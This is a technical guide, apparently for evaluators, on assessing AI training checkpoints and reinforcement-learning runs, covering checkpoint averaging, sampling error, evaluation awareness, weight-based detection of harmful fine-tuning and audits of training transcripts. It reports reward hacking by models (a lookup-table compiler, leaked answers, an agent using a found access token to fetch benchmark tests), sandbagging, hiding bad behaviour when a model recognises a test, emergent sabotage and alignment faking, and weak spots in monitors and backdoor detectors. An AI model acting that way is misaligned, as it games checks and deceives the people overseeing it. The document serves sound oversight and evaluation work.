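$$\theta_1 + \tfrac{3}{4}u_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}u_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}u_3$$

Averaging checkpoints keeps less of the changes made later in training, much as if the learning rate had been falling. *WSM* (2025) develops this connection in theory and converts various decay schedules into checkpoint averages. These are only approximately equivalent, because a model trained at a falling rate would have passed through different weights and received different gradients.

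*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether averaging checkpoints could replace lowering the learning rate by splitting a training run in two. One branch kept its learning rate constant for another 250 billion tokens while the other lowered it. An average of checkpoints from the constant branch did considerably better than the other branch early in training and eventually matched it.

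*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a larger trial, on a model with 120.6 billion weights trained on 25 trillion tokens. The developers saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens and averaged the checkpoints over windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens. Across 12 benchmarks, the best averaged checkpoint beat the latest checkpoint by 2 to 4 points while the learning rate was constant. The gap had nearly closed by the end of the decay. Averaging requires little beyond storing the checkpoints and running the tests. The developers estimate that similar readings from decay runs would have taken about 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of the pre-training compute.

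Those 2 to 4 points are probably slightly too high, since the developers chose the best of three windows at each checkpoint. If three scores have independent errors of 1 point each, the highest will be about 0.85 points too high on average. The errors here are correlated, so the true bias is smaller, but an assessor should still ask for one window fixed in advance.

Averaging checkpoints from too far apart in training can produce a misleadingly low score. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) combined checkpoints of the Baichuan2 model and tested them on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam. Averaging the checkpoints at 1,980 and 2,200 billion tokens gave 56.65%, while the later checkpoint alone scored 54.98%. Averaging the checkpoints at 220 and 2,200 billion tokens gave 25.26%, about the same as guessing. An evaluator who saw only that last score might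 wrongly conclude that the model had learned none of the material on the exam.

Averaging can also hide a real but temporary loss of ability. In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) judged methods by how consistently later checkpoints outscored earlier ones. On a programming test, the later of two checkpoints of their smallest model scored higher in only 57% of pairs, but in 85% after they averaged five checkpoints at a time. Their measure assumes that ability keeps growing, so a method that smoothed over a real loss would score better. Evaluators should therefore record the score of the latest single checkpoint next to the averaged one.

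When a decision depends on a checkpoint's score, a short learning-rate decay run gives a more faithful answer. At Nemotron's scale, a decay of 500 billion tokens takes 2% of the pre-training budget. Many developers also switch to better data at this point, which can make the result misleading because the score then reflects both changes. To test the checkpoint, the developer should keep the data mixture the same.

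### Fine-tuning briefly

The next step is to fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint to follow instructions and answer in the required format. Wang and colleagues found that their models ranked very differently before and after fine-tuning. A base model that looks weaker than its predecessor may therefore turn out to be stronger after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning a checkpoint to follow a test's format doesn't need much compute, since the examples only have to show the format. But the examples can easily teach the task too. The K2 team fine-tuned its flagship model on sessions recorded with the same terminal software as the test, so the rise in its score from 46.1% to 70.2% reflects better formatting, better habits and perhaps some new skill. Evaluators who want to know what a checkpoint could already do should use examples from harmless, unrelated subjects and report the rate of format errors before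 and after fine-tuning.

In tests of dangerous abilities, a model that refuses a task can look like one that is unable to do it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping versions with reduced safety restrictions for these tests, possibly with extra training in the ability being tested. Anthropic makes a "helpful only" version without safeguards. These versions are not suitable for testing behavior, because the extra training has changed it.

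Evaluators can get part of the benefit without any training by letting the model try each task several times. If it succeeds with probability p on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

When p = 5%, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds 56% of the time, so the measure can reveal an ability that a single attempt would usually miss. It requires generating 16 times as much output. It is useless for multiple-choice questions, because 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time. It also overstates how often a user who tries once will succeed, although an attacker who can check the results may well try 16 times.

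### Fixing the protocol and the token budget

Scores from two checkpoints are comparable only if the evaluators kept everything else the same, including prompts, tools, scoring code and the output limit. The K2 team used different evaluation protocols in pre-training and mid-training, and it warns readers not to treat the jumps between the two curves as gains. When evaluators have to change a test, they should run the old and new versions on the same checkpoint so that readers can tell how much of a jump came from the test.

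The limit on output can matter more than any of this. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. With 2.5 million tokens, the best current models had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours, and with 50 million they reached the same rate on tasks of roughly 14 hours. A tight limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these often matter most to safety.

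Checkpoints need to be compared at the same token budget, but the comparison can still mislead. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, and if later checkpoints do too, a low budget will make growth look slower than it is. Evaluators can check for this by testing at two or more budgets. If the score is still rising, the reported score is a lower bound. Testing at ten times the budget can cost up to ten times as much, so evaluators may have to reserve it for a few checkpoints. It also isn't worthwhile for every test, since every model levelled off within the usual limit on HealthBench, a medical test where a model can't easily check its own work.

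### Adding a safety margin

These remedies only partly correct the shortfall, so the developer should act before the measured score reaches the level of concern. Suppose a developer has decided to run a full evaluation if a model could solve 60% of a set of tasks, and an averaged checkpoint solves 45%. The evaluators add 6 points for sampling error and another 10 because better prompts and fine-tuning raised the previous model's score by that much. The total is 61%, so the developer runs the full evaluation. If the evaluators had not averaged the checkpoints, they would also have added a few points for the learning rate. If training will continue for weeks before the next test, they also need to add points for the improvement they expect in that time.

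A wide margin leads to some unnecessary full evaluations, but a narrow one is worse, and experience with one kind of test doesn't reliably predict results on another. Averaging added 2 to 4 points on Nemotron's benchmarks, while the K2-Horizon flagship gained 32 points on Terminal-Bench between the end of mid-training and release. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are trying to test a nearby checkpoint and then use automated measurements to confirm that later training changed little. It considers these methods not yet reliable and also advises allowing for techniques that outsiders discover after release.

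A surprisingly low score also deserves investigation, because it may come from a faulty set-up or from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Adding a fixed number of points to the score would not correct for either.

### How large a change has to be

Even a perfect procedure leaves sampling error. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about

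$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. K2-Horizon's flagship scored 70.7%, 78.0%, 78.1% and 84.9% after its four stages of mid-training, with standard errors of 3.2, 2.9, 2.9 and 2.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

| Stages compared | Change in points | Standard error of the change | Ratio |
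|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +7.3 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.1 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 and 4 | +6.8 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 and 4 | +14.2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

The rises from stage 1 to 2 and from stage 3 to 4 are each between one and two standard errors, and at least two are usually needed to rule out chance. The change from stage 2 to 3 is indistinguishable from zero. Only the overall rise from stage 1 to 4 is clear.

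This calculation is too cautious if the assessor only wants to know whether the model changed on these 198 questions. It treats the questions as a fresh random draw each time, which is right for estimating how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. But the K2 team tested every stage on the same questions and averaged 16 answers to each, so the remaining uncertainty about change on these questions comes from random variation in the 3,168 answers at each stage. The standard error of each change is then at most 1.1 points, and both of the larger rises are more than six times that size.

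To test whether an improvement extends beyond these questions, the assessor should compare the stages question by question. If dᵢ is the change in the success rate on question i, the standard error of the average change is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √198. If the standard deviation were 30 points, for example, the standard error would be 2.1 points, and the rise of 7.3 points would be convincing. An assessor should always request the results for each question, because this calculation requires them.

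Statistical confidence that the score rose does not establish why it rose. The learning rate had reached its floor by the end of stage 1 and stayed there, so a falling rate does not explain the later gains. The context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once, grew from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens over the four stages. An assessor should therefore check whether the stage 1 model ran out of room on some questions. If it did, part of the rise came from later models having room for longer answers.

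Small tests and long tables of results can both produce false alarms. AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so the flagship's rise from 81.3% to 89.2% between stages 1 and 2 is smaller than its standard error of 9 points. The team's table has ten scores for each stage, which makes 30 comparisons between neighbouring stages, and chance alone would push one or two of them past two standard errors. Scores on the programming test MBPP fell from 92.0% to 87.6% between stages 2 and 3, about 2.3 standard errors on its 500 problems, and then rose to 93.8%. It would be sensible to rerun the test before looking for a cause of the fall in the training data.

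### A sudden drop that reverses

The temporary fall in the 3.7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model's scores was far too large to be explained by sampling error. At step 20,000 of the first mid-training stage, the model's score was down about 28 points on MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 questions) and 15 on GSM8K (1,319 questions). Sampling error is greatest at a score of 50%, where the standard error of a change would be 0.6 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.9 on GSM8K. The falls were therefore more than 40 standard errors on MMLU-Pro and more than 7 on GSM8K. Even if the team had used only 500 questions from each test, the falls would have been about 9 and 5 standard errors.

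So either the test went wrong or the model answered differently at that step. The checks below, starting with the quickest, would help determine which happened.

| Check | If the test was faulty | If the model had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test again on the same file | The score usually returns to normal | The score stays low |
| Calculate the loss on the next training batch | It may differ from the log, which points to a damaged or wrong file | It matches the log |
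| Run another checkpoint with the same software | Its score is low too | Its score is normal |
| Read the answers marked wrong | Many are right, but the software misread them | They are wrong, unfinished or in a new format |
| Test the nearest saved checkpoints | They score normally | Some may show part of the drop |

A repeatable drop in score still does not prove that the model lost knowledge. The evaluators should measure the probability it gives to the right answers, then show it a few worked examples or fine-tune it briefly. If the score recovers, the model had only changed the way it answered. They can also average the checkpoint's weights with those of neighbouring checkpoints. If that restores the score, the weights had probably moved briefly in a direction that harmed the answers.

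*K2-Horizon* doesn't explain the drop. The training loss didn't spike and the score recovered quickly, so a real loss of knowledge seems the least likely explanation. A testing fault or a lapse in answer format fits better. An unlucky position of the weights is also plausible, because the learning rate was still at roughly 70% of its peak. But the flagship's brief drops on two other tests came in its fourth stage, when the rate was at a tenth of its peak, so a high learning rate can't explain all of these drops.

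If such a dip had coincided with a scheduled safety test, the developer might have recorded a reassuringly low score. Evaluators should repeat a test after an unexplained fall in the score, as they usually do after an alarming rise.

### Testing conduct from one checkpoint to the next

Ability tests measure what a model can do, while conduct tests check for behaviour such as deception, sabotage or helping with harmful requests. Developers publish the results of conduct tests in system cards, the reports that accompany major models. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers sandbagging, situational awareness and excessive compliance with harmful instructions, and includes a review of behaviour during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published later that year, has a section on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being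 tested.

Developers test more checkpoints than they report on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says that the company generally evaluates several snapshots and bases its decision on the release candidates and on trends during training. But unless the card specifies otherwise, its results come from the final snapshot. Outside readers therefore can't see most of the trends that the decision is partly based on, and an assessor with access should ask for them.

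#### Growing awareness of being tested

Evaluators have already lost some evidence because a model recognised that it was being tested. According to the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, as quoted by the blogger Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. The set also consisted of many variants of three scenarios, so it provided much less independent evidence than the number of runs suggests. An assessor who saw no bad behaviour in 300 independent tests could be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but a hundred variants of each of three scenarios would not justify that figure.

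In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced significantly more awareness of being tested than earlier models did. In the Opus 4.8 card, it described awareness of testing, and reasoning about how answers will be graded, as trends worth watching that so far seem to have only modest effects on behaviour.

Open checkpoints help show when evaluation awareness appears. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Bharadwaj and Kirk on the stages of OLMo 3. They found almost no spoken awareness in pre-training. Fine-tuning on example answers raised it substantially, training on pairs of better and worse answers suppressed it, and reinforcement learning raised it again. In related work, Aranguri and Bloom found that extending only the reinforcement-learning stage roughly doubled it. If spoken awareness falls between two stages, the model may still notice the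 test but no longer mention it. OpenAI recommends studying reasoning about oversight throughout training because such reasoning may not stay visible in the chain of thought.

A model can seem better behaved than it is if it recognises that it is being tested. Aranguri and Bloom found that this awareness inflated how often the model Kimi K2.5 refused harmful requests, and Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions. Awareness can also distort comparisons between checkpoints. Suppose a model behaves badly in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and 2% of those it does. If it recognises 10% of the tests at one checkpoint and 60% at a later one, the measured rate of bad behaviour falls from 9.2% to 5.2%, even though the model behaves the same as before in both kinds of test.

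Evaluators can report results separately according to whether the model recognised that it was being tested. They can also suppress the internal activity associated with this awareness and repeat the test. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises how Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, whose internal activity showed signs of awareness in about 29% of audit scenarios. With the activity suppressed, the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. It still behaved better than two earlier Claude models without suppression.

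hugobowne suggests treating the other 71% of scenarios as the more reliable evidence. That is reasonable, but the scenarios a model fails to recognise may also be the milder ones, and suppressing an internal signal may disturb more than awareness. Neither correction is good enough to stand alone. A comparison across checkpoints is most convincing if the evaluators applied the same correction to each one and the trend survives.

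### Looking for harmful fine-tuning in the weights

Since a model can recognise a test, it would help to have some evidence that doesn't depend on its answers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, propose a method called TRACE that compares weights without running the model. It estimates how strongly fine-tuning pushed a model towards complying with harmful requests:

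1. The assessor subtracts the weights of a trusted base checkpoint from those of the suspect model. What remains is the change made by fine-tuning.
2. The assessor fine-tunes several copies of the same base for reference. Some learn to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some to do ordinary tasks.
3. The software averages the changes in each group, then combines the refusing and ordinary groups into one harmless reference.
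4. It finds the mixture of the harmful and harmless references that comes closest to the suspect change.

If the best mixture contains an amount γ_C of the harmful reference and γ_N of the harmless one, the score is essentially

$$s = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

Amounts of 0.3 and 0.9 give a score of 0.25. A higher score should mean that a larger share of the training examples were harmful, but a score of 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of them were.

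Bao and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, training 190 checkpoints from each on data with 0% to 100% harmful examples. The rank correlation between the score and the share of harmful examples was 0.986 to 0.992, where 1 means a perfect ordering. They also trained matched pairs of models on identical prompts, teaching one to comply and the other to refuse. The scores separated the two, so the TRACE score depends on what the model learned to do, not only on the presence of harmful text.

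The reported chance that a randomly chosen harmful checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one was 0.911 against ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data, 0.988 for the matched pairs and 1.000 when the harmful data came from a different collection. The last figure is less surprising because that test compared complying with refusing, apparently an easier distinction than complying versus ordinary work. Across checkpoints from five stages of fine-tuning, scores also correlated with the success of attacks that try to extract harmful answers, with coefficients from 0.716 to 0.931.

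TRACE is much worse at detecting a kind of harm it has no reference for. When Bao and colleagues planted a backdoor that produced toxic answers after a trigger word, the sorting figure was 0.232. This is worse than chance, so TRACE tended to rank the backdoored models as safer. Adding references trained with the same kind of backdoor raised the figure to 0.721, which is still too low to conclude that a model is safe. An assessor who suspects an unknown backdoor would not have those references.

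The method works well with four to eight reference models of each type, or 12 to 24 short fine-tuning runs. Each run took 100 steps on a single GPU for the models tested, but a frontier model would need far more hardware. The trusted base is harder to supply, because if someone had already tampered with it, the tampering would be in both sets of weights and the subtraction would remove it. A developer's stored checkpoints are useful if the assessor can confirm from hashes filed during training that the base is the model from before fine-tuning. Bao and colleagues have tested the method only on supervised fine-tuning, in models of up to 32 billion weights. Nobody yet knows whether it can detect harmful behavior that a model learned through reinforcement learning.

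## Reading a reinforcement-learning run

A model in reinforcement learning has no reference text to predict, so an assessor has no loss forecast to compare the run with. The software still logs a number called the loss, but it is almost useless for judging progress.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task and two of them pass the tests. In a common method, the credit for each attempt is its reward minus the group's average:

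$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

If a model passes two of its eight attempts at a task, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets a credit of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The software then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. The credits add up to zero however good the model is, which keeps the loss close to zero too. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

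### The curves that replace the loss

Mean reward is the average score of the model's attempts at each training step, and it depends on the tasks as well as the model. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-weight model to work in teams of up to nine agents, using 147 environments, each a family of tasks with its own scoring. Their software chose tasks more often from environments where the model's scores were changing fastest, so environments it had mastered came up less often.

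A schedule that shifts training toward harder environments can make a healthy run look bad. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 90% to 95% in an easy environment and from 10% to 25% in a hard one. If the software samples both equally at first but later samples the hard one 80% of the time, mean reward falls from 50% to 39% even though the model has improved at both. An assessor should ask for a separate reward curve for each environment.

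Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. Entropy normally declines somewhat as the model settles on methods that work. If it collapses, as it did in the smallest K2-Horizon model, the attempts in a group become nearly identical and receive the same reward, so learning stalls.

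A model's output can become more varied without its behaviour improving. In terminal tests before reinforcement learning, the K2-Horizon flagship sometimes got stuck sending interrupt commands, and 61.8% of consecutive turns in these loops repeated the previous commands exactly. *K2-Horizon* reports that reinforcement learning cut this share to 0.3%, but the model still got stuck in loops nearly as often.

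The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has moved from the one that started the stage:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here x is a task, y is a response, π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is the starting model. If the starting model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 50% of the time and the model in training does so 90% of the time, the KL is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats.

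A harmful habit can spread without raising the KL much. Suppose the starting model used some trick in one response out of 10,000 and the trained model uses it in half of them. The smallest KL compatible with that change is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.0001} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9999} \approx 3.9 \text{ nats}$$

for a whole response. Spread over 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0004 nats per token, which nobody would notice on a chart. The curve also depends on the developer's choices. Some developers subtract a multiple of the KL from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point, and some replace the reference model partway through, which resets the curve to zero.

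Response length can change for good or bad reasons. Between the end of mid-training and release, the K2-Horizon flagship went from 43.6 turns per terminal task to 24.9, and the share of turns it spent checking its work fell from 17.4% to 11.7%. Greater efficiency is a likelier explanation than carelessness, because its pass rate nearly doubled over the same period and two stronger models, Fable-5 and GPT-5.5, spent similar shares of their turns on checks (10.4% and 11.8%). Length can also depend on the time limit, which Zarov and colleagues raised during their run, so their later sessions could last longer for that reason alone.

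Reward on held-out tasks shows whether the improvement extends beyond the training set. The Avalon model's average on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% at step 200. Held-out tasks are weaker evidence if they share a grader with the training tasks, because a trick that earns undeserved reward in training will usually earn it on new tasks too.

### When reward rises and the work gets worse

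In a hypothetical training run on programming tasks, the reward is the share of attempts that pass the tests in the model's sandbox, the closed-off computer environment where it works. An assessor independently checks the same solutions by running new tests outside the sandbox.

| Step | Training reward | Pass the independent check | Rewarded without a real solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0% |
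| 100 | 48% | 46% | 2% |
| 200 | 62% | 42% | 20% |
| 300 | 82% | 30% | 52% |

Up to step 100, the model mostly gets better at programming. Then it learns to make the tests pass without solving the task, and this replaces honest work even on tasks it could have solved. Suppose, in a group of eight attempts, one cheats and passes, and three of the seven honest ones pass. The average reward is 0.5. The cheating attempt gets a credit of +0.5, and the honest attempts average −0.07, so training pushes the model towards cheating.

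The other curves would probably not reveal this. Entropy would fall as the model settled on the trick, responses might get shorter, and KL divergence would rise, but all of this also happens when a model learns to do a task as intended.

Reading transcripts can reveal the problem earlier than the curves do. At step 100, the gap between training reward and the independent check is only 2 points, which is easy to dismiss as noise. But about 4% of the rewarded attempts are already fraudulent, so a random sample of 100 of them has an almost 99% chance of including at least one fraudulent attempt.

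A more extreme case occurred in the Avalon run, where one environment asked the agents to write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agents could see the test programs, and the sandbox contained an existing compiler, gcc, because other tools needed it. One agent ran gcc on the test programs and stored the results in a table, which its "compiler" then used to look up the answers.

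As a defence, the environment already graded each compiler again on altered copies of the programs. But the copies differed only in names and spacing, which the agent had built its table to ignore. The table matched all 518 altered programs, and the compiler scored 1,247, when the best honest score was 289. After Zarov and colleagues made deeper changes, such as adding redundant parentheses, the table failed on 98.6% of the programs. Anyone who saw only the reward would have thought this was by far the best compiler in the run.

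### Auditing the transcripts during training

Zarov and colleagues inspected their environments before training, but most of what they learned about the flaws came from watching the model exploit them. Every one to three days, they extracted records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions, including tool results, errors and rewards, and ran four kinds of check on them.

| Check | What it looks for | What it can expose |
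|---|---|---|
| Run-wide invariants | Sessions with two final results, results accepted after the end, rewards that are not finite numbers | Faulty reward accounting |
| Health rates | Sessions lost to errors in the environment or infrastructure | Environments that no longer work properly |
| Signatures | Reads of grader files, searches of later code history, downloads from code-hosting sites, feedback that resembles an answer | Known ways to obtain the solution |
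| Score clusters and top sessions | Many sessions with exactly the same score, and the three best sessions in each environment | Constant answers and new tricks |

Software can do the first two checks using only logged numbers and events. Checking for signatures requires the text of the model's commands and the replies it received. For the top sessions, the auditors reconstructed the program the model had submitted and checked what it did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

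The most common fault was leakage. In 60 of the 147 environments, the model received some form of the reference answer, often in feedback meant to help it try again. In one coding environment, about a fifth of the tasks still had the finished solution on another branch of the repository in the sandbox.

Clusters of sessions with the same score exposed simpler tricks. One task was to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result. In another environment, an agent that was supposed to write a server in Rust submitted a Rust program that merely started a Python server.

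When the team closed one shortcut, the model often found another. After they removed later code changes from the environment OpenSWE, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, and the rest averaged 0.05. The sessions with downloads therefore received about 87% of the reward in that sample, though some of them may also have done useful work.

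Some unearned reward leaves no suspicious text in the transcripts. In a cricket-betting environment, the model won 61.8% of its bets, while a well-calibrated market implied a win rate of 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the model remembered some results from pre-training. A transcript in which the model remembers a result can look just like one in which it predicts well, so the only hint came from the statistics.

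The four checks leave gaps. Reading the three top-scoring sessions from each environment covers 441 sessions per round, between 0.4% and 4% of the total, and searching for signatures finds only tricks that are already listed. Both checks could miss a new trick that earns middling scores. Adding a random sample of rewarded sessions would help, as the invented run above illustrates.

The team merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories during the run. A fix that closes a loophole lowers the reward without making the model worse, so an assessor needs the dates of these fixes to interpret the reward curves.

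Transcript audits also miss behaviour that the training tasks never call for. Zarov and colleagues tested checkpoints in three invented scenarios, involving an AI takeover, a cyberattack and a doctored safety report. Throughout training, the model almost always refused to take part in the harm. But in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, it became less likely to report the problem to a human, a decline that no reward curve could have shown. The researchers suspect this happened because training didn't reward such reports, but their experiments don't isolate the cause.

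### Auditing the attempts that passed

The K2 team ran a narrower audit on its released flagship, which had passed 500 of 712 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks, eight attempts each). For each pass, the team used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge whether the agent had solved the task itself or exploited something in the environment. GPT-5.6 Sol read the full record of the attempt, the task, the reference solution and the test output.

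The judge flagged 24 of the 500 passes (4.8%), and all 24 came from ten tasks. Counting them as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%.

| What the agent did | Flagged passes |
|---|---|
| Read the expected answer in the task's set-up files | 8 |
| Copied the fix from the original project's public repository | 5 |
| Used the truth visible in files supplied with the task, such as code history | 5 |
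| Downloaded the benchmark's own solution and tests | 4 |
| Manipulated the tests | 2 |

In one attempt, the agent had to recover a damaged database but accidentally deleted the data it needed. It found a GitHub access token on the machine, located the task in the benchmark's public repository, and wrote "Jackpot!" when it reached the official test. It then recovered the records from the repository's copy of the data. The word "Jackpot" appeared in four of the 500 passing transcripts, and the judge flagged all four.

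In those four cases, the agent carried out the procedure itself but succeeded only because of the leaked information. A more lenient auditor might have accepted them, which would put the pass rate at 67.4%, so the overall result hardly depends on how strict the auditor is. A judge that missed many cases would matter more, so an assessor should have people read a sample of the passes it cleared. False alarms become the bigger burden in a large training audit, where a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 honest sessions would produce 1,000 of them.

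The audit covers benchmark attempts by a finished model, so the cheating inflated its score without changing the model. In training, passing by cheating would have made the model more likely to cheat again. The audit also can't show where the cheating came from, since the flagship's reinforcement learning included no tasks related to Terminal-Bench. The team also ran earlier checkpoints on these tasks, and applying the same judge to those attempts would help show at what stage the cheating began.

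### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

Misalignment can appear abruptly when a developer fine-tunes a model on narrow examples of bad conduct, and Anthropic researchers found that it can also result from reward hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early with a code that signals success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

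The model did not exploit the environments much at first. When it learned to do so consistently, the reward curve would have looked like good progress, but the model's results on the researchers' misalignment tests worsened sharply at the same point in the run. Nothing in the training had rewarded the other bad behaviour. The model pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about different ones, and it cooperated with malicious actors. When asked to work on code for research into detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

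Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chat-style tests, but the misalignment persisted in tasks where the model acted as an agent. An assessor who tested only conversations would have concluded that the problem was gone. Three other measures worked better:

- The developer can prevent the hacking, for example by repairing the environments or penalising the tricks.
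- More varied safety training can cover situations other than chat.
- With "inoculation prompting", the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this task. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

Inoculation probably works because the model no longer learns to connect cheating with breaking the rules. The same trick can therefore have different consequences depending on whether the model had permission to use it, so an assessor reading transcripts needs the instructions that came with each task.

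The experiment shows that this kind of spread can happen. It is weaker evidence of how often the spread happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied knowledge of the tricks and chose vulnerable environments. The Avalon model also exploited many environments but almost always refused to take part in harm. The two results are compatible, since Zarov and colleagues used another model, repaired environments throughout the run and tested only a few scenarios. When hacking first shows a sustained rise, it makes sense for an assessor to run conduct tests on checkpoints from before and after the rise, including tests of the model as an agent.

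### OpenAI's conditions for continuing a run

Recent incidents arose while models were still in development, which fits the view in AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run that used tools.

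The new monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after detection. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the monitored models use to generate their output.

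OpenAI's September guidelines call for a safety case before a run starts or continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

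The main requirements, as 卜 reports them, rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Requirement | What telemetry can show | What someone has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Review datasets and graders | Unusual scores, and the dates of changes | Tasks, grading instructions and highly rewarded attempts |
| Keep transcripts that nobody can alter | Whether the set is complete and unchanged | The transcripts |
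| Pause the run if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time | When the alert, the acknowledgement and the pause occurred | Whether the behaviour was harmful |
| Investigate the causes of serious incidents | Which checkpoint, data and settings to rerun | What the model did in the original run and the reruns |

To review datasets and graders, OpenAI wants AI agents to find and repair environments where hacking earns reward, and people to check the data too. The review should include what the grader can see. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concerns OpenAI's accidental grading of private reasoning, and the reviewer mostly agreed with the company's analysis. Reward could look normal during such a mistake, so someone has to inspect the grader's input to find it.

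An assessor can easily verify the automatic pause from timestamps, but an acknowledgement only proves that someone responded. OpenAI wants monitors that catch nearly all known types of misconduct, and sensitive monitors tend to raise many false alarms. If a monitor checks 100,000 sessions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff receive about 100 false alerts daily and may start acknowledging them without reading them. An assessor should read a sample of dismissed alerts. Planting transcripts with known misconduct would also show how many the monitor catches, but not whether it would detect types of misconduct nobody has thought of.

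Another person looks for holes in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run alone. The leaders responsible for the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Telemetry can confirm that training waited for these decisions, but whether the dissent was serious depends on its arguments and on whether its writer had access to the raw transcripts or only to the training team's summary.

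If a serious incident occurs, OpenAI wants researchers to find its cause through ablation or resampling experiments. In an ablation, they could return to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared and train two copies, one with the suspect environment and one without it. If the copy trained with it misbehaves in 30 of 200 tests and the other in 4, the environment probably contributed, though they should repeat the comparison with other random seeds. In resampling, they could restart the model many times from different points in one transcript. If it rarely misbehaves when restarted before a certain error message but often does when restarted after it, the message probably triggered the behaviour.

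The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026) reports in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. The later models' transcripts might not reveal that connection, so the developer needs a record of which checkpoint produced each dataset and score.

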